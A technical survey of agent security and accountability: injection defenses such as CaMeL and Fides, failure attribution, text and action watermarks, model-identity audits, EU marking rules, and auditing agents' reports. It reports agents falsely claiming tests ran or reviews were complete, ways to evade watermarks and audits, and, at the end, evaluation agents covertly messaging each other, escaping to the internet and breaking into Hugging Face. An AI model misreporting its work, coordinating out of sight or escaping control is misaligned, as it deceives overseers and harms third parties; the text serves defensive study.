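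In some tasks, the planning model's next action depends on what a page contains. Fides can then have the second model return a yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, where Fides completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks with its checks on. No attack broke the policy, but the team had labeled as untrusted every kind of field that the benchmark's attacks use. An operator would not know those fields in advance.

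### Other tracking systems

CaMeL separates planning from untrusted data more strictly. One model turns the user's request into a program before it can read any untrusted text, and a second model, which has no tools, extracts information from pages. The software that runs the program tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags at every tool call (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

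Estimates differ on how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss on AgentDojo comparatively modest. Sequeira and Iqbal (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, found that CaMeL let through only 31.0% of harmless runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined. AgentDyn contains open-ended tasks, which are hard to plan before reading anything, so the choice of tests may explain much of the difference. Sequeira and Iqbal were also comparing CaMeL with their own system.

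That system, Agent-Sentry (unrelated to AgentSentry), has the agent report the source of each argument and compares the pattern with earlier runs. Because these reports are only declared provenance, the software also searches the claimed source for the value, and a language model decides unclear cases. Tracking the source helps when the same address is the right recipient in one task and an attacker's target in another, because a list of approved addresses cannot distinguish the two cases. In the headline result, Agent-Sentry allowed 95.1% of harmless runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks, but its rules were fitted to those same runs. On runs held out from fitting, it allowed 87.1% of harmless runs and blocked 93.2% of attacks.

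*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which examines the log after a run to find untrusted content, even if the agent has paraphrased it or stored it in memory for a later session. NeuroTaint first checks whether the arguments of a sensitive call copy the untrusted text's wording or resemble its meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made the same call with the untrusted text replaced by something neutral, rather than replaying the run to check.

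NeuroTaint scored an F1 of 0.928 on a benchmark that Cai and colleagues built, while a baseline based on Fides scored 0.522. The benchmark mainly tests the kinds of flow NeuroTaint was designed for, and the baseline treats almost any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as a sign of influence. On InjecAgent, an existing security test, the two scored nearly the same.

A refused tool call can also influence later steps. Suppose an agent tries to read a protected file and receives the error "permission denied". The error shows that the file exists, and the agent could email that fact to an attacker without reading the file. Chinaei's system, ARM, therefore records refusals and links each one to the next tool call, which it blocks. This rule would stop a harmless email that came right after a refusal, but could miss a leak several calls later. Read literally, the published algorithm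 also treats the new block as a refusal, so it would block the following call too.

| System | Security result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Blocked 99.3% of attacks | Allowed 31.0% of harmless runs; 26.6 seconds per run |
| Fides | No attack broke the policy | Completed 41% to 59% of harmless tasks, depending on the area, against 70% to 99% for an unprotected agent |
| Agent-Sentry, held-out runs | Blocked 93.2% of attacks | Allowed 87.1% of harmless runs; about 5.5 seconds per run |
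| NeuroTaint | Found 93.5% of flows from untrusted sources | 16 false alarms in 200 harmless scenarios; 0.25 seconds per unit of execution |
| ARM | Blocked three constructed attacks | Less than a millisecond per check; no measured false-alarm rate |

Only the CaMeL and Agent-Sentry figures come from the same tests. Argument-level labels on the recipient are a good starting point for an operator who wants to prevent unauthorized emails, because the correct recipient usually comes from the user. Message bodies are harder to protect this way, because most useful briefings contain text from outside sources.

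### Finding the step that caused a failure

When a run fails, the operator wants to know which step was responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error caused the failure. A mistake that the agent later corrected does not count.

Step accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right step. For agent accuracy, the method only has to identify the right agent, which is easier because an agent may act many times. For runs with only one agent, such as the recall briefing, agent accuracy would always be 100%.

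Some studies also accept near misses. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the right one. On short runs, this can make a method look better than it is. The recall run has 11 operations, counting model calls and tool calls, so with a tolerance of five steps, a method that always named the sixth operation would be scored as correct wherever the right step was.

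Researchers test these methods on recorded runs with labeled errors, such as those in TRAIL and Who&When. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses a test set of 184 failed runs. With so few runs, chance alone can shift a measured accuracy by about seven percentage points in either direction, so a small difference between methods is weak evidence that one is better. The paper compares its method with AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task on about 2,500 failed runs with labeled steps.

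A language model may not be the best tool for this task. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) presents a small system that generates no text. On Who&When, the system found the exact step more often than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them.

Large errors remain common on difficult runs. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model and measured how far each prediction was from the right step. Most predictions were within five steps on the automatically generated runs in Who&When, but many were more than 30 steps away on the hand-crafted runs. The paper's own method, AgentLocate, made the fewest large errors, though a larger model might do better.

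Tests can also make the task unrealistically easy by giving the method the correct final answer. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds this answer in most experiments because operators investigating a real failure often do not have it.

A predicted step is therefore best treated as a possible cause. An operator can test it by correcting the step, replaying the run from there several times, and checking whether the failure disappears. In the recall run, deleting the sales statement from the file-writing call would fix the briefing, which suggests that step 4 caused the failure. But if a faulty compaction summary had already attributed the sales pause to notice A, correcting the summary would probably fix the briefing too, and the summary would be the step responsible because it came first.

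## Identifying text written by a model

People outside the run often have only the finished text. Suppose the colleague expands the recall briefing to about 1,000 tokens and forwards it to a journalist. The document contains sentences by the model, paragraphs copied from notice A, a table that a tool returned and the colleague's own edits. The trace would help separate them, but the journalist doesn't have it. The text alone can still provide evidence that a model wrote some of it if the model's word choices contain a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers can't notice but a detector can find.

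### A green-list watermark

The easiest watermark to analyze uses a secret key to favor some tokens over others. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) describes this approach as the most common one for language models. Before the model picks a token, software combines the key with the preceding token and uses the result to select part of the vocabulary, called the green list. It then slightly raises the scores of the tokens on that list. The list changes from token to token, so no particular word becomes noticeably more frequent. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

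Let *γ* be the share of tokens expected to be green by chance. In a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, the test is

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green token count in unmarked text. Suppose *γ* is 0.25 and the model wrote a passage of 100 tokens, 40 of them green. The expected number is 25, so *z* = 15 / √18.75 = 3.46. Only about 7 in 10,000 unmarked passages of that length would have 40 or more green tokens. The test treats tokens as independent, so a detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

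Suppose this passage sits among 900 copied tokens, of which 225 are green, the number expected by chance. The whole document then has 265 green tokens, compared with an expected 250, so *z* = 15 / √187.5 = 1.10. About one unmarked document in seven would score at least that high, so the watermark goes undetected. The excess is still 15 green tokens, but the standard deviation has grown from 4.3 to 13.7. With the same density of green tokens, the model would have to write about 316 of the 1,000 tokens to bring *z* back to 3.46. In a document of 10,000 tokens, it would have to write 1,000.

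### Searching for marked passages

One remedy is to test every stretch of 100 tokens separately, but a document of 1,000 tokens has 901 such stretches, and each could produce a false alarm. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 1%, a simple correction would require 45 green tokens in a stretch, so the passage with 40 would still go unnoticed, even when the stretch matches it exactly. Longer passages are much easier to find. With the same share of green tokens, a passage of 200 tokens has a *z* of 4.90.

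WaterSeeker, an earlier method, saves computation by first scanning for suspicious regions and then searching for exact boundaries only within them. Other methods look for change points, where the statistics of the text change. In unmarked text, the *p*-values from a watermark test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while in marked text they cluster near 0. *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025) illustrates the change-point approach with a 500-token text that alternates between unmarked and marked segments of 100 tokens. The algorithm found a boundary near each of the four true ones, including one that was a single word early. This is one example with clean boundaries, so it doesn't give an error rate for documents that people have edited.

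*Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) criticizes earlier change-point methods for treating the start and end of a watermarked passage as unrelated changes. It also says that most earlier algorithms are too slow for long documents. Its algorithm, WISER, looks for intervals in which the statistics depart from normal and then return. The paper proves that WISER is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true boundaries as the amount of text grows.

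Heavy editing of watermarked text leaves scattered marked tokens instead of continuous passages. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) therefore tests individual tokens and separates three tasks: detecting that some watermark remains, finding some of the marked tokens, and classifying every token. It derives limits on what any test of this kind can achieve. A journalist may thus have good evidence that a model contributed to a document without being able to identify which words it wrote.

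### Where there is little room for a watermark

A watermark depends on the model having more than one plausible next word. Suppose the software adds 2 to the score of a green word, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If the green word and a non-green word were equally likely, the green word's probability rises from 50% to 88%. If its probability was only 1%, it rises to 7%. This smaller change provides little evidence of the watermark and makes an error more likely if the other word was the only correct one.

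The watermark in Claude does not change the probabilities in this way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), it is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. This method uses a secret key and the few preceding words to compute the random number that settles each choice of word, and the detector checks whether the words fit the key. Copied text would dilute this watermark too, since it fits the key only by chance.

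A watermark that changes only the source of randomness can't mark words the model has no choice about. Anthropic's example is a sentence about Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". In the recall briefing, the figure of 12,400 and any quotation from the regulator are also fixed. Code often has to be exact too, although its comments leave more freedom. Most tokens in a structured tool call carry no watermark because they are brackets, field names and values such as the colleague's address, but a long email body inside the call could carry one.

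The harness's sampling settings can also weaken the watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, whose text may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the temperature or either of two related settings. An operator who needs marked output should therefore record these settings and check with a detector that text generated under them is still marked.

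### Rewriting and misleading matches

Editing disrupts a green-list watermark at more positions than the editor changes. If each list depends on the preceding token, replacing one token disrupts the evidence at that position and the next. Suppose a marked passage has 200 tokens, 80 of them green, and an editor replaces every fifth token. This disrupts 40% of the positions, so the expected surplus of green tokens over chance falls from 30 to 18, and *z* falls from 4.90 to about 2.9.

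A full rewrite by a person removes the watermark, while a rewrite by another model can replace it with that model's own. If a subagent running on one company's model writes notes and a main agent on another company's model paraphrases them, the final text could carry the second model's watermark and no trace of the first model's. Likewise, a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, whoever wrote the original.

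A match is therefore better evidence of who chose the words than of who supplied the content. Anthropic warns that its detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. The watermark also contains no information about the user, the organization or the conversation, so it couldn't link the briefing to a particular run. If the journalist who wrote article B had used Claude, a paragraph the agent copied from the article might match even if the agent ran on a different model.

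*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* cites two further problems. Attackers may be able to learn a watermark's pattern from enough output and imitate it, which is known as watermark stealing. A model trained on another model's watermarked text can also inherit the watermark. Failing to find a match is even weaker evidence than finding one, because the text may be too short, may have been edited, or may come from a model whose key the detector doesn't have.

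### Detectors that need no key

Statistical detectors use features that are common in model-written text, such as highly predictable wording or favorite phrases. They don't need a key, so they can be applied to text from models that have no watermark. But these features also occur in human writing, and they change as new models appear. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content describes the detection of unmarked content as not yet mature.

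Documents that mix copied and model-written text are particularly difficult. A single score for the whole document can hide one model-written paragraph among nine copied ones, as *z* did in the dilution example. Scoring each paragraph separately gives the detector less text to judge, and false alarms add up over paragraphs as they do over tool calls. A detector can also correctly flag a copied paragraph because a model wrote the original web page, so the flag wouldn't show that the agent wrote it.

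A detector is thus useful for deciding which passages to investigate, but a poor basis for accusing someone. Searching the web for a passage may be more informative, because if an earlier page has the same wording, the agent or the colleague probably copied it.

### Watermarks in an agent's actions

Outside services often have access to an agent's actions but not its text. For example, a website can log which pages an agent opened. Researchers have therefore tried watermarking the agent's choice of actions. *Agent Guide* (2025), an early method, has the model assign probabilities to possible behaviors and uses a key to favor some of them.

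Favoring certain actions can do more damage than favoring certain words, since a slightly worse choice early in a run can affect everything that follows. In *AgentMark*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) embed an identifier in planning choices, such as which tool to use or which subgoal to pursue next, using a method designed to preserve the agent's performance. They report recovering the identifier even from partial logs.

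*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a watermark carried by an agent's choices of action. At every step, software must be able to list all the permitted actions, and the owner must log the probability of each. A verifier with the key can then check whether the agent's choices fit an owner's identifier, without access to the model. Software can't list every possible free-text response, so the agent writes a single search query without the key, and the query carries no watermark. Anyone with the key could fabricate evidence for any owner, so the scheme assumes that all key holders are honest.

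Short runs carry little information. If the recall run contained five free choices between two equally likely options, they could encode at most five bits, and an unmarked run would match the watermark by chance one time in 32. An action watermark can help an owner recognize its agent's activity in someone else's logs, but it can't help the journalist, who has no record of the actions.

### Checking which model is behind an interface

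Even the operator may not know which model wrote the text, because a provider can advertise one model and serve another. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.8% of the tested reseller interfaces failed an identity check. The paper's own test relies on models having different preferences among equivalent tools.

The test gives a model 20 kinds of task, such as scheduling a meeting, with several tools that could each do the job. It repeats each task 50 times, shuffling the order of the tools. The auditor runs the same test on a trusted copy of the claimed model and compares the results:

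*D* = Σₐ (*r*ₐ − *s*ₐ)²

Here *r*ₐ is the share of all responses in which the trusted model chose option *a*, and *s*ₐ is the share for the suspect interface. For example, with one task and two tools, if the trusted model chose the first tool 80% of the time and the suspect chose it 50% of the time, *D* would be 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18.

To judge whether *D* is too large to be chance, software pools the responses for each task, splits them randomly into two groups and recalculates *D*. It does this 1,000 times. If the original *D* exceeds 95% of the recalculated values, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

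AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs of 36 open models, and never reported a difference when one of these models was compared with itself. It also distinguished all 36 pairs of nine OpenAI models. Tests based on wording did equally well on the open models, but were misled by hidden instructions that providers add to requests. When Wang and colleagues added such instructions without changing the model, AgentProv raised a false alarm in 1 of 15 comparisons, while the two main wording-based tests did so in 10 and 8. A full audit takes 1,000 queries and typically costs less than a dollar.

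The results on real services are harder to interpret because nobody outside the providers knows which models were running. AgentProv accepted seven of nine third-party interfaces, while one of the text-based tests accepted only one. A provider can also evade AgentProv by mixing models. The test accepted an interface that served the real GPT-4o for half of the requests and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini for the rest.

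A rejection shows that tool choices differ, but a long hidden instruction could also cause that difference. The test also applies only to the interface as it is during the audit. An operator who wants evidence about the model behind the recall briefing should do the test close to the time of the agent's run, since a result months later would not settle which model produced the briefing.

### Marking duties in the EU

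Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as artificial, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

A code of practice published in June 2026 sets out how to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and about 190 organizations had done so by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Providers that don't sign still have to meet the legal duty and must show that their own methods are adequate. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarizes what the code requires for text:

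| Kind of text | Required marking |
|---|---|
| Text in a file format such as PDF, Word or HTML | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens | A watermark |
| Text of less than 200 tokens | No watermark |

The code's threshold corresponds to about 150 words. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, says watermarking harms quality only in very short texts. Markdown is plain text, so briefing.md would probably count as free-form, and with only three statements it would need no watermark. The expanded 1,000-token version would contain a watermark only where a model had chosen the words.

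Signed metadata is a digitally signed note attached to a file. Claude adds such notes to supported image files under an open standard called C2PA. The signature shows definitively who issued the note and whether it is intact, but the metadata is lost when someone copies the text into an email or takes a screenshot. A watermark stays in the words in those cases, though it gives only a probability. Neither method shows whether the content is true.

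Checking for a watermark requires the provider's cooperation. The code lets providers limit detectors for free-form text to verified experts for now, and Anthropic currently offers its detector to some companies and to groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers. No single detector works for all models. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service, so that people don't have to query each provider separately. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists this requirement among the main changes in the final code.

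Correcting grammar doesn't trigger the marking duty, but summarizing does. Sources disagree about translations. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* reports that the Commission's guidelines exempt them, along with source code, while Orrick lists them as not exempt. Providers of coding or translation agents may want to check the guidelines directly.

Separately, the guidelines from the European Commission (2026) require providers to design agents that tell the people they deal with that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The guidelines make an exception where this is obvious, as with an internal assistant for trained staff, but a colleague who receives an unexpected email may not realize that an agent sent it. A watermark alone doesn't meet this requirement because the recipient can't see it. The guidelines suggest a visible AI label at the top of such an email.

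## Testing claims about what an agent did

At the end of a run, an agent tells the user what it did. The trace of that run is often enough to test this report. The company that operates the agent may also make general claims to customers or auditors, such as "a person approves every external email". These claims cover many runs, and testing them requires records of actions that the agent's own log may have missed.

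### Comparing self-reports with logs

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of their tool calls. The data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working on their own code. It contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

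A language model split each closing message into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, software looked for a tool call that involved it. The model judged the claims this rule could not classify, about half of the total.

By this method, 35.3% of claims had no support in the log. The figure is unreliable because the model counted too many claims as supported. In a sample of 99 claims, it counted 66 as supported, while a person reading the same logs counted only 36. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore treat 35.3% as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The human check is also limited because it allowed only yes or no. In an earlier round that allowed "partial", 77% of the judgments were "partial".

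One agent reported "All tests pass," but it never ran a test. Its log contained twelve actions that read files or ran commands, and every command was a text search through the test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote repository, but its log ended with a command that only lists changes.

A false claim can also come from the agent's plan. The study reduced each plan, log and report to a sequence of action types, such as read, write and execute, and calculated

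repair = (LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)) / |*R*|

Here *R* is the report, *P* is the plan, *L* is the log, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence that two of them share in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and execute, skips the last step, but reports all three. Repair is then (3 − 2) / 3, or about 0.33, which means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Repair rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). The measures themselves may produce part of this correlation, because a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report poorly.

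### What the omission figure measures

The study's most prominent figure is an average omission of 0.906, where

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to / all logged actions)

The average closing message omitted 90.6% of the agent's actions, mentioning about one in eleven. This figure mostly reflects how short the reports were. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, each of which could match only one action. With those numbers, a report would omit at least 1 − 4/59 = 93% of the actions even if every claim were true. The figure doesn't measure how much of the message was false, or how much of what mattered the agent hid, since it gives a file search the same weight as a deleted database.

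In the recall run, "sent" refers to one of the five tool calls and the other four go unmentioned, so omission is 0.8. If a lenient judge counted the call that opened notice A as the "check", omission would fall to 0.6, but the agent's message would be no more accurate.

### How often reports are wrong

A stricter study of the same collection gives a better estimate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) labeled 435 reports by hand and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.2% of them. That figure is a share of reports, whereas the 35.3% above is a share of claims. The accuracy figures for the detectors they tested imply that about a fifth of individual claims were unfaithful. They also used a different standard, counting a claim as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or it clearly went further than the records,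 and leaving it unresolved if the evidence was missing.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often after the agent had done real work and run real tests. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Another reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy" when the health check had tested the previous version. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether a check ran and whether it tested what the agent claimed.

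Admissions of failure seem more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which agents build other agents, all nine of the builders' unsupported reports claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to spend most of the checking time on claims of success.

Software can do much of this comparison. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that found 87% of unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When they simply asked the same model to look for unfaithful claims, it found only 60%. They also wrote the labels, so the detector may share some of their errors.

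### "I have checked and sent the briefing"

The agent's closing message in the recall run contains two claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the briefing | The trace contains the call to the mail tool, and the mail gateway recorded the delivery | Supported |
| The agent checked the briefing | The trace contains no checking step between writing the file and sending it | Unsupported |

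If the agent checked the file, it must have done so in its chain of thought, so a reviewer should read that if the harness saved it. If the harness didn't, it is fairer to call the claim "unsupported" than "false". The error about sales doesn't prove that the agent skipped the check, because an agent can check a file and still miss a mistake.

"Checked" is also vague, since the agent might mean only that it had read the two pages before writing. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a claim that is easier to measure, that an agent had reviewed every file. They gave 12 models five review tasks and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review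 was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose that it had left files unread.

Smyth and colleagues found that agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Requiring agents to use subagents improved coverage, but most of the reviews that were still incomplete were misleading. The researchers used large collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so these rates do not apply to every task.

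An operator can make an agent's claim "I have checked" testable by requiring the check as a separate step. Before sending the briefing, the harness could require a saved list that pairs each statement with a passage from its source. Without that list, an accurate closing message would be, "I sent the briefing, but I have no record of checking it against the sources."

### Turning an operator's statement into an auditable claim

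An operator's claim needs more preparation because it covers actions by many agents or over a long period. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence:

1. The policy and its version.
2. The scope, meaning which actions and which period the claim covers.
3. The records needed, who writes each one, and whether the auditor can get them.
4. The rule for reaching a verdict.

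The claim "Our agent is safe" cannot be tested because it names no policy, period or records. Agreeing on these before the audit prevents the operator from narrowing the claim after someone finds an email that contradicts it.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show a violation within its scope. It is supported if they show that the auditor has a record of every action in scope and that each one met the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. This test extends the framework in *Auditable Agents* (2026) for checking whether a single action complied with a policy.

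### The external-email case

Zhao illustrates the method with a hypothetical case. A firm's agent summarizes documents and emails them, and the firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version of this claim covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of policy P-7, each of these emails needs a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the agent sends the email.

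The auditor compares the agent's log of what it tried to send, the authorization server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings do not show what the agent sent |
| Email 19: the logs agree on recipient and attachment, with approval at 10:02:11 and delivery at 10:02:15 | This email met the policy |
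| Email 23: the user confirmed it in the agent's chat window and the gateway delivered it, but the server's complete log has no grant | This email violated the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
| Email 31: the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The gateway's log has four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log has three | Undecidable for the extra email |

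Email 31 may have had a grant in the lost log, so calling it a violation would be a mistake. The auditor can still report the loss of the log as a separate problem. The extra email has no matching grant, but P-7 covers only emails the agent sent, and the sender of this one is unknown.

### Why one exception is enough

The March claim has the form

for every email *e* in *E*, approved(*e*)

where *E* is the set of emails in scope. One email without approval makes this false, whatever the other emails show. Email 23 therefore settles the matter even though the evidence on email 31 is missing. The server's log does have to be complete for the period in which someone could have approved email 23, or the auditor might mistake a missing entry for a missing approval.

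Support requires the whole of *E*, and the agent's log alone cannot show that it contains every email, as explained earlier. Zhao proves that a claim cannot be supported unless the evidence meets three conditions:

1. **An independent record.** Something must rule out unrecorded violations, such as a gateway that every external email has to pass. The auditor compares the logs in both directions, to find deliveries the agent did not log and logged emails that were never delivered.
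2. **Approval bound to the action's arguments.** If the policy requires a person to approve each action, an independent record must show that they approved this recipient and this attachment.
3. **Completeness as well as integrity.** An intact log can still be missing actions, so the auditor has to check the two separately.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The agent must also have no way to bypass the gateway.

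### Approving the exact action

The confirmation for email 23 fails the second condition because the agent's own software wrote it. The same entry could appear whether or not a person clicked "approve". *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, likewise does not count a confirmation inside an agent's interface as authorization until the software ties it to a grant from the authorization server. A working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is not yet a finished standard.

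The grant also has to specify what the person approved. A grant for "send an email" would cover any recipient. Munoz (2026), in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, proposes a signed record tied to the exact bytes of the request, so the record would no longer match if one character of the address changed. Zhao warns that constant prompts may lead people to approve without thinking, but exact approval doesn't require a prompt for every email. P-7 lets one grant list several documents for the same recipient.

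In the recall run, briefing.md did not yet exist when the user asked the agent to email a colleague, so the request covers the recipient but not the text. If the company applied a rule like P-7 to internal email, the agent would need a second approval between steps 4 and 5 that included the file's hash. That approval would show which version the user accepted, but not whether they had noticed the unsupported sales statement.

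### Six common claims

Zhao applies the method to six claims that operators often make:

| Claim | What would settle it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers for the model, tool definitions and controls in the run's records match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
| Every external action is logged | The agent's log and an independent record match in both directions | Whether an action avoided every recorded route |
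| A person approves every external transmission | A valid grant covers each action and its arguments | What the person understood |
| The agent follows policy P | The policy's text and version, applied to the records for the two claims above | Whether it obeyed rules about meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held by another party, and a separate comparison with an independent record | Whether anyone could tamper with the log, and events that no second record covers |
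| Our evaluation shows that the agent catches excessive permissions | Named versions, a repeatable run, and a comparison with a trivial method for each data source | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

The last claim shows why a score needs a baseline. On a benchmark for finding agents with more permissions than they need, a set of rules scored an F1 of 0.654 overall, while flagging every agent scored 0.601. The rules did clearly better than this baseline on some of the six data sources and slightly worse on two.

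### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that an operator's log may be missing actions but contains no false entries. Tests by Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can both leave out actions and record false ones. The results about when support is impossible still hold, because the possibility of false entries only makes the evidence less conclusive. A verdict of "contradicted", however, could be wrong if it relies on a false entry. For email 23, the gateway shows a delivery from a shared account, and only the agent's log shows that the agent sent it. If that entry were false, a person might have sent the email, and the claim would not cover it. The gateway could close this gap by recording which program sent each message.

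The proofs also assume that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's owner. This could fail if someone stole the login, or if the agent approved its own request through a browser where the user was already signed in. Sending the approval prompt to the user's phone makes this harder.

The standard for support is also very strict, since one missing record among thousands prevents it. Financial auditors use sampling and ignore errors too small to matter, but Zhao leaves both aside. An operator could instead make a weaker claim that sampling can support. If 300 randomly chosen emails all had valid grants, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all emails lacked one, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The sample has to come from the gateway's list, because the agent's log would exclude any emails the agent failed to record.

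Zhao has not tested the method on real audits, so how often it would reach a verdict other than "undecidable" is unknown.

### When there is no independent record

Many operators will not have the records this method needs. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Records of the agents' actions were clearly visible in 37, but only four clearly described a checker independent of the agent. One person did most of the classification, and the systems may have controls that their documentation leaves out.

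A more careful reading of the agent's log is not a good substitute. Dai and colleagues had three language models examine logs and label their own evidence. The models overstated the share that rested on more than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points. An auditor can still do several things:

- **Look for traces elsewhere.** Recipients have copies of emails, banks have records of payments, and code-hosting sites log changes. These can reveal a violation, but they rarely cover every action.
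- **Narrow the claim.** "Every email in the agent's log had a grant" is testable without a gateway, as long as nobody presents it as a claim about every email sent.
- **Repeat the check.** Running the tests on the saved code shows whether they pass now. It does not show that the agent ran them.
- **Return "undecidable" and name the missing record.** The operator can then start keeping it, although this will not settle claims about the past.

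The last option could reward an operator for losing its logs, since a missing record can prevent a verdict of "contradicted". A customer can reduce that incentive by making record-keeping a separate duty in the contract, so that losing the log is itself a breach.

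## Reconstructing a run after an incident

An investigation after an incident may start from only an alert, whereas an audit starts from a claim someone has made. The investigators have to find out which agents took part, when the trouble began and which records survive. The best-documented case is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI agents. Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside team each reconstructed it from different records, and their accounts do not fully agree.

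### From the first notes to the disclosure

OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks them to exploit flaws in software. It meant them to work separately and offline, apart from access to Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents turned Artifactory into a message board and a route to the internet. The main dates come from OpenAI's technical report:

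| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in Artifactory during training, and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team observed some of this late in the month |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took administrator control of Artifactory, which later failed under the load | On-call staff looked into an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation continue |
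| 5 to 7 July | | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, closed the known holes and resumed its evaluations |
| 8 to 10 July | Set up a new message board, regained internet access and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 to 21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI computing cluster | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July; OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July |

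OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which would have caught the early activity according to its later test, were not running on these evaluations.

### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion without the agents' transcripts. It used its own platform logs and some of the agents' logs, which it obtained after it began responding to the intrusion. The agents' logs came from a machine outside both companies that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face matched commands in these logs to entries in its own and recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The true number of actions may be higher, since it could retrieve only part of the agents' logs. It published the timeline on 27 July as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), and Schneier quotes the summary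 in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

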